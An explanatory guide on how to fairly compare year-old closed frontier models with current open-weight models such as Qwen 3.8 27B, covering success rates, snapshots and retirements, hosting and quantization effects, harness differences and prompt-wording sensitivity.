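# How to compare older frontier models fairly with current open-weight models on practical tasks

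## What is being compared, and which question the comparison answers

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given date. Most frontier models are closed, meaning people can use them only through the maker's service or hosts the maker has licensed. An open-weight model is one that anyone with the right hardware can download and run. People who use both kinds often express the gap as a length of time, saying that today's open-weight models do what the best closed model did about a year ago.

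The programmer Simon Willison (2026) made a claim of this kind on 16 August in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*. He wrote that a year earlier the model would have been "competitive with the best and most expensive of the proprietary models". Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had released Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, two days before, and Willison had been running a 17 GB copy on a laptop and a small desktop machine. It drew a pelican on a bicycle, marked the pelicans in a photograph, built a web page for displaying such marks and answered a question about how a piece of software handles logins.

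Benchmark measurements make the remark plausible. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model of any size 93 days behind in December 2026. To test the remark on practical work, someone would have to specify which closed models count as the best of August 2025 (OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, is an obvious candidate) and which tasks the comparison covers, since Willison's own list is short and leans towards code and images. For the remark to be true, the 17 GB file would have to succeed on those tasks about as often as the older models, under stated conditions. "Competitive" would also need a margin, because a model with nine successes for every ten of its rival's is competitive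 on some readings and not on others.

Willison didn't run any of the August 2025 models alongside Qwen, and he mostly reports one try for each task and setting. This isn't a serious fault in the post, since he was reviewing a new release and made the claim as an aside, but the claim still needs a test.

### Models, prompts and runs

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines open-weight models as those whose makers publish this file for download, and closed models as those whose makers keep it and sell access. Qwen 3.8 27B has 27 billion parameters, which would fill 54 GB at 16 bits each. Willison's copy fits into 17 GB because of quantization, which stores parameters at lower precision. The maker of a closed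 model can change the model sold under a product name, so a comparison has to name a snapshot, a fixed and dated version.

Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Someone who remembers what GPT-5 could do in 2025 may well be remembering what the ChatGPT system could do.

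A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, and the drawn token joins the text from which the model computes the next step. In an explainer on sampling, Raschka uses an example with five possible tokens, whose probabilities are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. Two independent draws from that list agree with probability

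0.50² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.07² + 0.03² ≈ 0.34,

so two attempts from the same prompt would part ways at this token about two times in three. The user can lower the temperature, a setting that shifts probability towards the likeliest tokens. At a temperature of 0.5 the leading token's share rises from 0.50 to about 0.73, and the chance of agreement to about 0.58.

Many steps in real text leave less choice than this one, but a long output has a great many steps. Willison's pelican took 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 tokens of output. Once two attempts diverge, they continue from different texts. A tester can remove the randomness by always choosing the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. The lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705* point out that repeated generation then gives the same response. This helps with debugging but doesn't show how often the model would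 succeed under the settings people normally use.

The prompt is the input, including the instructions and any documents or images. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, instructions and retries. Willison asked the question about logins through Pi, a coding harness that let the model open and read files before it answered. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent (a model that takes a series of actions with tools) means testing the model and harness together.

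The tester also chooses sampling settings, such as temperature, and the reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning text the model generates before answering. Willison found the default reasoning effort so high that a request for a circle took several minutes. A run, which Anthropic calls a trial, is one complete attempt from a fresh start. A one-shot result comes from a single run with no follow-up or retry.

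### Tasks that have no benchmark

A benchmark is a standard set of test items with an agreed scoring method. A non-benchmark task is work someone wants done that has no standard test set or agreed score. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) describes ten days of such work, in which the model turned news feeds into a morning digest, and renamed and filed scanned PDFs so that their owner could search them.

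People have reasons for preferring their own tasks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real use, which they attribute to common tests being out of date, narrow, or contaminated (the test questions were in the training data). A test's age matters especially when the two models were released a year apart. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "every benchmark is a product of a particular era" and that it is a mistake to judge models of all dates on a single set of benchmarks. A test that was hard in 2025 may be so easy in 2026 that two quite different models both score near the top.

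Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers for *From Feelings to Metrics*, nearly all of them technical and most of them daily users of AI tools. Of these, 82% had tested models informally with their own prompts or tasks, and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Respondents most often chose fit with their workflow and style as something benchmarks fail to measure. Because the volunteers came through social media, the percentages probably overstate how common informal testing is among users at large, but the reasons they gave are still informative.

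A practical task becomes a small benchmark once somebody fixes the prompt and decides beforehand what counts as success. Lasn (2026), in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, did this with everyday laptop jobs such as pulling data out of sentences, writing small functions, answering database questions and reading screenshots. Lasn wrote down the right answer to each of 138 checks before running any model, then scored three sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 4. Another person could repeat or dispute that count, which is hard to do with an impression. However, the checks cover only what Lasn thought to write down, and a digest can get every fact right and still be tiresome to read.

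### The success rate

The quantity to compare is a success rate: the share of runs that would succeed if the same kind of task were attempted many times under the same conditions. It depends on at least five things, so it helps to write them out:

R(m, p, h, s, T)

Here m is the model, p the prompt, h the harness, s the settings and T the kind of task. Testers estimate R, which they don't observe directly, from results such as seven successes in ten runs.

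Each of the five can change the result, starting with the kind of task. Anthropic notes that every task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% for one and 50% for another. If a person's work is split equally between these two, R is 70%; if nine jobs in ten are the easier kind, R is 86%. Two people with different mixes of work can therefore correctly report different success rates for the same model.

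The same setting can improve results on one task and worsen them on another. When Lasn switched reasoning on, the largest Gemma model went from 10 working functions out of 10 to 5, while the smallest went from 5 correct database answers out of 8 to all 8. Each group had too few checks to show the exact size of the effect, but the results are a reason not to assume that more reasoning always helps.

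The harness is harder to isolate. Anthropic reports that harness design substantially affects long coding jobs. Buntz (2026), in *We installed Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter qwen3.5-9b AI on a USB hard drive*, ran the same weights on one machine through two interfaces and asked which company had made the model. The model answered Google in one interface and, correctly, Alibaba in the other. Hidden instructions in the second interface could explain the difference, but so could sampling, because Buntz reports only one answer from each.

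Itzhak and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on how the prompt affects a comparison between OpenAI's closed GPT-5.1 and its open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, using 100 short programming problems. If only one answer passed the tests, that answer won. Otherwise, three language models, including the two being compared, judged the answers from the standpoint of an invented user. When that user was a beginning student, GPT-5.1 won 3% of the comparisons with the original wording, 6% after a neutral paraphrase, and 77% after software rewrote the problems to suit the student. The result therefore changed little with rewording alone but reversed when the prompt seemed to come from a beginner. However, the experiment measured preference more than success, and agreement between human and automated judges was low on the rewritten prompts, so some of the swing may come from the judges' own biases.

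The claim "Model A is better than model B" is therefore incomplete, because it compares two values of R without specifying R's other four inputs.

### Three questions

There are three common ways of filling those places, and people tend to slide between them:

- (a) Does today's open-weight model match what users got from the older model when it was new?
- (b) Which set of weights is more capable when both get today's best methods?
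- (c) Which is the better choice now, at a given cost?

Question (a) is about what people could get done. The older model keeps the prompts, harness and settings that its users had at release, and the open-weight model gets whatever its users have now. If harnesses improved in the meantime, the improvement counts in the open-weight model's favour, which is correct for this question because users benefit from it.

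Question (b) compares the two models' weights, and a tester who gave one model a better harness could mistake its effect for better weights. Each model should get the prompt, harness and settings that suit it best, so that the tester compares the highest R each can reach. Finding that combination is called elicitation. Nobody can be certain of having found the maximum, so in practice fairness means spending similar effort on elicitation for both models.

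The answer to question (c) also depends on price, waiting time and the cost of repairing failures. The comparison may not include the older model at all, because someone choosing today can buy a current closed model instead.

An example with invented numbers shows how the answers differ. A firm wants to turn scanned invoices into spreadsheet rows, and a run succeeds if every field in the row is right.

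| Set-up (invented figures) | Success rate | Cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Older closed model, with the prompt and chat window of its release | 70% | $0.12 |
| Older closed model, in a current harness that checks totals and retries | 90% | $0.20 |
| Open-weight model, in the same current harness | 80% | $0.02 |

Suppose that each model has its best prompt and settings in the current harness. The open-weight model wins on question (a), 80% to 70%. The older model wins on question (b), 90% to 80%, because its weights are better and its original harness lowered its score. The answer to question (c) also depends on the cost of finding and correcting a bad row. At $1 a correction, an invoice costs $0.22 on average with the open-weight model (2 cents plus 20% of $1) and $0.30 with the older model in the current harness. At $5 a correction, the open-weight model costs more, $1.02 against $0.70.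 The two cost the same at $1.80 a correction. A headline that open-weight models have "caught up" could therefore be based on the answer to (a) and a rebuttal on the answer to (b), and both could be correct.

Willison's remark is closest to question (a), but not an exact match. He imagines the file arriving a year early and doesn't say whether the software of 2026 would come with it.

Other verdicts on the same model concern different comparisons. Pedal Assist Coding's *Qwen 3.8* (2026) quotes Willison's passage, then places the model's coding output between Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, the smaller members of Anthropic's range, and below Claude Opus. The post doesn't name the Claude versions, so it may not contradict Willison, though it reads like a correction. If it means the Claude models on sale that August, its ranking is little evidence about those of a year earlier. A Chinese news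 report, 智东西's *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026), makes a stronger claim than Willison did, placing Qwen 3.8 27B ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 Max, a closed model only about six months old, on some benchmarks. Those scores came mainly from Qwen's own tests, and the report includes a commentator's warning that independent checks were still to come.

On question (c), the users' accounts are mostly about speed. Pedal Assist Coding found that Qwen took 15 to 20 times as long as Claude Sonnet to do the same work. In Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, one combination of graphics card and software took roughly 30 minutes to produce its first token from a very long input, a delay the testers blamed on the software. Willison, who rated the model level with the best of 2025, wrote that only its slowness kept him from using it every day. The owner of the PDFs at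 TerminalBytes did not complain about speed, because the model does that work in the background.

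## Which version of each model is tested

GPT-5 is only one candidate for the best closed model of August 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 came out the same month, and Google's best model at the time was Gemini 2.5 Pro. By early December 2026, GPT-5 was the only one of the three still available through its maker's standard service, and it was due to remain there for only about another week. A tester has to find out which models are still available before planning a comparison, and then check that each result is labelled with the model that produced it.

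### Names and snapshots

Software sends requests to a closed model on the maker's computers through an API, and each request includes a model name. Some names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refer to one fixed version, called a snapshot. Others are aliases, which the maker can switch to a different model. Google switched the alias gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, so a tester who used it in April and again in June tested two different models.

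A date in a model's name is good evidence of a fixed snapshot but doesn't guarantee one. In May 2025 Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected the older name, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, to it. In June Google redirected the same name again, to the finished model. Results filed under that name could therefore come from any of three versions.

Makers also differ in how they handle requests for retired models. A request for a retired Claude model fails with an error. Google has instead redirected requests for several retired models on its Gemini API. Requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since October 2026. A redirect is worse for a tester than an error, because an old script keeps working and records the new model's answers under the old model's name.

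### Which closed models still run

The table shows each model's status on its maker's own API in early December 2026. The OpenAI dates come from OpenAI, with earlier shutdowns taken from its *Deprecations*, and the Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The Google entries come from Google's release notes, except for the change to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which comes from a third-party copy of those notes, Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

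| Model | Date of version | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Shut down on 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | Shutdown set for 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | August and November 2024 | Available until 14 January 2027 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Available until 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Available until 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Available until 1 April 2027 |
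| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Retired on 5 August 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Retired on 30 November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Available until 22 January 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Available until at least 5 February 2027 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | Shut down on 1 June 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Requests go to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026 |
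| Gemini 3 Pro preview | November 2025 | Requests go to Gemini 3.1 Pro preview since 9 March 2026 |

Claude Opus 4.1 was available for exactly a year, and GPT-5 will have been available for sixteen months when it is retired. Claims about "the best model of a year ago" are therefore hard to test, because that model is often about to be retired when someone makes the claim. Willison published his remark eleven days after Anthropic retired Opus 4.1.

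OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring its main models and Anthropic at least 60 days, but some users can lose access before the announced date. Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed 16 October 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model remained available after that date, but from 18 September Google limited the 2.5 models to people who had used them before, so a new user could not run a test planned for October. Users in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date* also reported errors from that model before its announced shutdown date.

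Another host may keep a model available longer. Anthropic notes that Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud follow their own retirement dates. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash by name on 16 November, more than a month after the Gemini API began redirecting both. Google Cloud says a retired name on that platform typically produces an error, so a successful request there is somewhat better evidence that the old model produced the response.

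For question (a), which concerns what users got at release, the API snapshot may be the wrong version to test. Many people used GPT-5 through ChatGPT, which ran a chat variant. OpenAI shut down the matching API name, gpt-5-chat-latest, on 23 July 2026.

Anthropic has gone furthest to preserve retired models. It acknowledges that retiring a model takes away access researchers need for comparative studies, and it has committed to keeping the weights of past models long term. Outside testers can't use stored weights until the company offers access to them, and Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. One retired model, Claude Opus 3, is still available to paying subscribers and to API users who apply, though Anthropic doesn't commit to doing the same for every model. OpenAI and Google don't promise to preserve weights in their retirement policies, though OpenAI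 may sell some developers dedicated capacity to run a model after its shutdown date.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

In the spring of 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the complaint by giving the March and June snapshots the same questions. The results looked dramatic, and news outlets soon reported that GPT-4 had declined.

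One test used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that checks programming exercises automatically. The prompt asked for code only, and an answer counted as a success only if the site accepted the model's unedited output. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June snapshot had started to put three backticks before and after its code. Chat windows use these marks to format code, but code submitted with them won't run. When the researchers removed the marks in a later edition of the paper, the June snapshot scored 70% and the March one stayed at 52%.

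Another test asked whether a number was prime, and GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 98% to 2% between the March and June snapshots. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried composite numbers too and concluded that the March snapshot nearly always answered "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always answered "composite". On their reading, neither snapshot could do the task, and only the default answer had changed. They distinguished a model's capability, meaning what it can do with suitable prompting, from its behaviour, meaning what it does with a particular prompt.

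After adding 500 composite numbers to the test, Chen and colleagues still found a drop in accuracy, from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on that list, so this behavior could explain the June score but not the March one. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the June snapshot being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step.

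Question (a) is largely about behaviour, and question (b) is largely about capability. Someone whose program expected bare code in June 2023 did get worse results, but the same figures would have misled someone asking which weights wrote better code. A tester can avoid this mistake by saving the raw output as well as the score, so that other people can rescore it under a different rule. Chen and colleagues published their models' answers, which matters more now that OpenAI has retired the March snapshot and the date it set for retiring the June one has passed.

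### When only old outputs remain

If the older model is no longer available, testers can still compare the open-weight model with the older model's saved outputs. Medical researchers do something similar when they use historical controls, comparing patients on a new treatment with the records of earlier patients. *Randomized versus historical controls for clinical trials* (Sacks, Chalmers and Smith, 1982) examined studies of six treatments and found that 44 of 56 studies with historical controls favoured the new treatment, compared with 10 of 50 randomized studies. This was mainly because the historical control patients had done worse than the randomized ones, which made the new treatment look better than it was.

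With saved AI outputs the largest bias probably runs the other way, because people keep and share the results that impressed them. Suppose an older model succeeded at some task half the time, and each user tried four times and saved the best result (invented figures). The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94,

so the archive would show a success rate of 94%. An open-weight model that succeeds in 70% of fresh runs would look clearly worse while being clearly better. People also share failures that are funny, which biases an archive in the opposite direction, and a collection of screenshots rarely shows which motive produced it.

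A screenshot of an old ChatGPT answer may leave out earlier messages, standing instructions or a web search, and it seldom shows the settings or which model answered. Old scores may reflect the standards of their time, so the tester should score the old outputs again alongside the new ones. The tester can also use only the tasks that people happened to save, and prompts that have been public for a year may be in the newer model's training data.

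These comparisons can still be informative. An international guideline for drug trials, *ICH E10* (2000), reserves outside controls for cases where the treatment has a dramatic effect and the disease follows a predictable course. For models, a dramatic effect would be something like the newer model succeeding in 18 of 20 fresh runs at a task where even the best saved outputs fail. Because the bias towards saving good outputs favours the older model, removing it would only strengthen the case for the newer one. If the saved outputs look better than the new ones, that is much weaker evidence, because selection alone could have produced the difference.

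A complete archive of every run, including the failures, with the exact prompt and settings, is far better than a collection of favourites. In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed conditions for using historical patients as a comparison group, and they carry over quite well to models. The earlier patients should have had the same precisely defined treatment, met the same entry rules and gone through the same assessment, preferably by the same investigators. For models, that means the same prompt, task list and scoring, and the same tester if possible.

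If the archive includes an open-weight model from the same period, the tester can also run that model again to check whether conditions have changed. Its success rate should be about the same as before. A large difference would suggest that the harness, the host or the scoring has changed, and that the closed model's old results aren't comparable with new ones.

Even a perfect archive mostly answers question (a), because it records the results people got with the prompts and software of the time. It can't fully answer question (b), because nobody can test a retired model with a better prompt or a newer harness. Anyone who may want that answer later should run the closed model before it retires, on more tasks than the current comparison needs, and keep the results somewhere safe. OpenAI's Evals service, where some developers stored their tests, was due to close on 30 November 2026.

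### The same weights on different hosts

An open-weight model has no retirement date, but models with the same name can still behave differently. The maker may publish updates. In November 2026, for example, Google Cloud added DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, an update to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with better reasoning and coding. Two hosts can also get different results even when they start from the same file.

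In August 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how much the choice of host affected scores for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It ran the same 30 competition mathematics problems 32 times each on a range of hosts. The median score was 93% at several hosts, 80% at Microsoft's Azure and 37% at CompactifAI, which served a compressed copy. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure's older serving software ignored the reasoning-effort setting and ran every request at medium. Someone who tested only on Azure would have mistaken this software fault for a weakness in the model itself.

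Tool use seems especially fragile. In September 2025, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, released a test for hosts called K2 Vendor Verifier, later renamed Kimi Vendor Verifier. It sends a host thousands of fixed requests and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. It measures whether the model calls a tool in the same cases and whether each call fits the schema, the required format for the tool's inputs. A call with a missing field may fail even if the model chose the right tool.

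*Chasing 100% Accuracy* (2025) describes this test as run by the developers of vLLM, a free program that many hosts use to run models. Moonshot's service made more than 1,200 valid tool calls, while vLLM made 218 with the same Kimi K2 weights. Much of the trouble came from the chat template, the rule for turning a conversation into the single stream of text that the model reads. Models are trained with particular markers between speakers, and vLLM was leaving out the one that opens the model's turn. It also garbled empty messages and rejected some valid calls because their labels had an unexpected form. After repairs, vLLM's count rose to 971 with no change to the weights.

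A host can also set a model's context limit well below what the model supports, which is harder to notice. The context is all the text the model can take into account at once, including its own reasoning. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, used a default limit of 4,096 tokens for much of 2025, while Willison's pelican took about 25,500 tokens of reasoning and output. With a limit that low, the software may cut off the answer or discard the beginning of the prompt, which can make the model seem forgetful.

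Hosting problems affect closed models too. In September 2025 Anthropic described three faults in its service that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers over the previous weeks. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different context length, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to that model. The snapshot's name stayed the same while this happened. A tester can reduce this risk by spreading the runs over several days.

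### What quantization costs

Quantization rounds each parameter to one of a limited set of values, 256 with 8 bits or 16 with 4 bits. If the parameters in some part of a model lie between −1 and 1 and the values are evenly spaced, rounding changes a parameter by at most about 0.004 at 8 bits and 0.067 at 4 bits. Practical methods reduce the effect of rounding by choosing a separate scale for each small group of parameters and by keeping the most sensitive parts at higher precision. Willison's copy averages about 5 bits per parameter.

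Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization*. At 8 bits the models performed almost as well as the originals. At 4 bits the losses were noticeable. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 74.7 to 69.3. Losses were much greater at 3 bits and below. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), however, tested reasoning models, many of them based on Qwen, and found essentially no loss when a good method reduced only the stored parameters to 4 bits. It found significant risks below that, with larger losses on harder problems.

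The two studies used different tests and methods, so their results don't really contradict each other, but together they show that the label "4-bit" isn't enough to tell how much quality a model has lost. Neither study covers Qwen 3.8 27B. Running part of the task list on its full 54 GB version too, through a hosting provider if necessary, would show directly what the 17 GB file has lost, given enough runs to separate the effect of quantization from random variation.

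Which copy to test depends on the claim. Willison was writing about a model running on a laptop, so the tester should use the compressed file, even with its faults. For a claim about the model's weights in general, the tester should use the full-precision file, with either the maker's recommended software or a host whose results match the maker's own. Testing the older closed model on its maker's service and the open-weight model on a badly configured host would be unfair.

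### Keeping the evidence

Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep it unchanged indefinitely. Years later, a tester can confirm that the file has not changed by comparing its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. The tester should also save the serving software, since a new release can change the results.

Closed models have no equivalent, and the difference grows with time. In 2028 a tester will be able to run Qwen 3.8 27B with a better harness than anyone has today, but under current plans few new GPT-5 results will be possible after December 2026. A closed model that stays available may still lose some of its settings. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the API version dated 21 October 2026, so repeating an older test of Claude Opus 4.6 that changed the temperature requires an earlier API version.

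For each closed model, the tester should record:

- the exact name sent in the request, and any version name that came back with the answer
- the host, the API version, and the date and time of every run
- the announced retirement date, and any redirect in force at the time
- for archived outputs, who saved them and why, how many attempts there were, and which prompts and settings are unknown.

For each open-weight model:

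- the maker's full version name, the source of the file and its checksum
- the quantization method and file size, or the precision that the host states
- the serving software and its version, or the host and the date and time of every run
- the chat template and the context limit
- the result of a check against the maker's own service, if there is one.

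## Prompts, tools and reasoning effort

Once both models are running, the tester still has to choose a prompt, a harness and settings. There are two reasonable ways to do this fairly. The tester can use identical conditions, where both models get the same prompt, harness and settings, or tuned conditions, where the tester spends the same effort on each model to find what suits it best. The choice can matter a great deal. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a test in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same day.

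### Identical or tuned conditions

The argument for identical conditions is the usual argument for a controlled experiment:

1. A score depends on the model, the prompt, the harness and the settings.
2. If two scores differ and only the model has changed, the model accounts for the difference, apart from chance.
3. With the same prompt, harness and settings for both, only the model changes.
4. The difference in scores is therefore due to the models.

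This is sound, but the conclusion applies only to the prompt and harness tested. Another prompt could reverse the result, and the prompt people already have often favours one of the models. Someone who has used a closed model for a year has usually kept the wordings that worked on it, and will test a new model with the same prompt. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1, it warned developers in its guide that "existing prompts optimized for other models may not immediately work with this model" (quoted in *Prompt Migration*, 2025), because GPT-4.1 followed instructions more closely and inferred less of what the user had left unsaid.

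*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested instructions tuned for one model on other models and found that the other models' accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. This loss is small, and the comparison is unfair mostly because the model that the prompt was written for keeps its gain.

The argument for tuned conditions starts from that problem:

1. The tester wants to know what each model can do, and a poor prompt can hide it.
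2. Different models do best with different prompts and harnesses.
3. With equal tuning effort, each model gets about equally close to its best.
4. The difference between the tuned scores therefore reflects a difference in capability.

Step 3 is the weak step. A tester who knows one model's habits will get more out of an hour spent on that model. The tester also decides when to stop, and can easily keep going while a favourite is behind. Even when the tester has no favourite, models respond differently to the same effort. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) applied six automatic tuning methods to eight models, and some scores rose, some stayed the same and some fell.

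OpenAI and ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, disagreed publicly in 2026 about whether to test models with provider-specific settings. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which was deliberately plain. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI pointed out that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. According to The Decoder, ARC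 Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that comparisons stay fair.

By September ARC Prize was testing models in two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which retains reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize uses the first to compare models through one minimal interface and the second to measure how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. It now publishes both scores with labels.

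Writers can easily leave out the harness when they quote a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the 99.9%, and news outlets compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained the mistake and admitted that TNW had made it too. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is still a very large improvement.

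Whether to use identical or tuned conditions depends on the question. Question (b), about the weights, calls for tuned conditions. Question (a), about what users got, fits neither approach neatly, because each model keeps the set-up its own users had, however badly that suited it. For question (c), about the better choice now, a firm should test with rewritten prompts if it will rewrite them for a new model, and under identical conditions if it will only switch models inside an existing program.

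### How much the wording matters

Small changes to a prompt can affect a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as colons, spaces and capital letters. Across 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. A format that helped one model often didn't help another. When one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least two points in one format, it trailed by at least two points in a different format about 14% of the time.

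In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of prompts across 20 models and 39 tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

These were mostly small models, and they are now very old. Some of the sensitivity may also have come from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 prompt templates on seven models in *Flaw or Artifact?*. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template when answers were scored by a rigid automatic method. It hardly changed when another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. With that change in scoring, the agreement between templates' rankings of four open-weight models rose from about 0.3 to 0.92,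 where 1 means the same order every time. The backticks that sharply lowered GPT-4's coding score in 2023 were also a scoring problem. A tester should read some of the failed outputs before concluding that a model is sensitive to wording.

Better scoring doesn't remove the sensitivity from open-ended tasks, though, and there are measurements on current models. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026), in *AlienBench*, asked ten models to describe a creature from another planet. Three language models then counted how many of ten features, such as symmetry and locomotion, differed in kind from those of Earth animals. The researchers also tried five other wordings of the basic request. These are the average scores for Qwen 3.8 27B and Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from September 2026:

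| Opening of the prompt | Qwen 3.8 27B | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine a creature | 4.54 | 4.26 | 0.28 |
| Picture an organism | 7.63 | 6.57 | 1.06 |
| Describe a creature | 4.40 | 3.80 | 0.60 |
| Imagine a living being that evolved | 7.03 | 4.50 | 2.53 |
| Think of a creature | 3.90 | 3.97 | −0.07 |
| Envision a creature | 3.47 | 3.93 | −0.46 |

A tester who happened to write the fourth prompt would report that Qwen was clearly more inventive, and one who wrote the last would report that Opus was slightly ahead. The reversal itself isn't well established, because each new wording had only ten runs per model and the two negative differences are small enough to be chance. The change in the size of Qwen's lead is harder to put down to chance. (The score also rewards long descriptions, so it is a measure of unusual features in the text more than of imagination.)

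All ten models scored higher with "Picture an organism" than with "Imagine a creature". Perhaps "creature" suggests an animal, while "organism" also includes plants and microbes. If so, the prompts differ slightly in meaning, which is a common problem with paraphrases.

Repeating a single prompt won't show how much a model's answers depend on the prompt's wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to choose 20 genes from the same data using two similar prompts. For some models, the two lists had very little in common, even though each prompt gave almost the same list every time.

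### A procedure for prompts

The remedy is to let the prompt differ between models. This takes more work than using the same prompt for both, but most of the work is simple.

1. Write down what the task is, what the model will receive and what counts as success, before drafting any prompt.

2. Collect several wordings, perhaps five or six. They should come from more than one person if possible, and from people who haven't polished them on either model. A language model can write more, but somebody has to read them. When Mizrahi and colleagues checked their machine-written paraphrases by hand, they rejected about 10% for one benchmark and 16% for another.

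3. Run both models on every wording, and treat the wordings as a sample from all the prompts that a user might reasonably have written. The result is then the average difference, with an allowance for having tried only a few. In the table above, Qwen's average lead is 0.66 points and the standard deviation of the six leads is 1.06. The standard error, which estimates how much the average would typically vary from one set of six wordings to another, is

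 1.06 / √6 ≈ 0.43.

 With so few wordings, a 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.8, so these six don't settle which model scores higher.

4. If the question calls for tuning, set the budget before starting and make it the same for both models: the same number of candidate prompts, the same tuning tasks, and a limit on hours or money. The tester should keep a log of what they tried. An automatic method takes away some of the tester's influence, although it has preferences of its own if one language model writes all the candidates, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did in several of the methods that Lesort and colleagues tested.

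5. Keep the tuning tasks apart from the test tasks. Lesort and colleagues split 1,118 chess puzzles into two equal halves, tuned prompts on one half and reported scores on the other.

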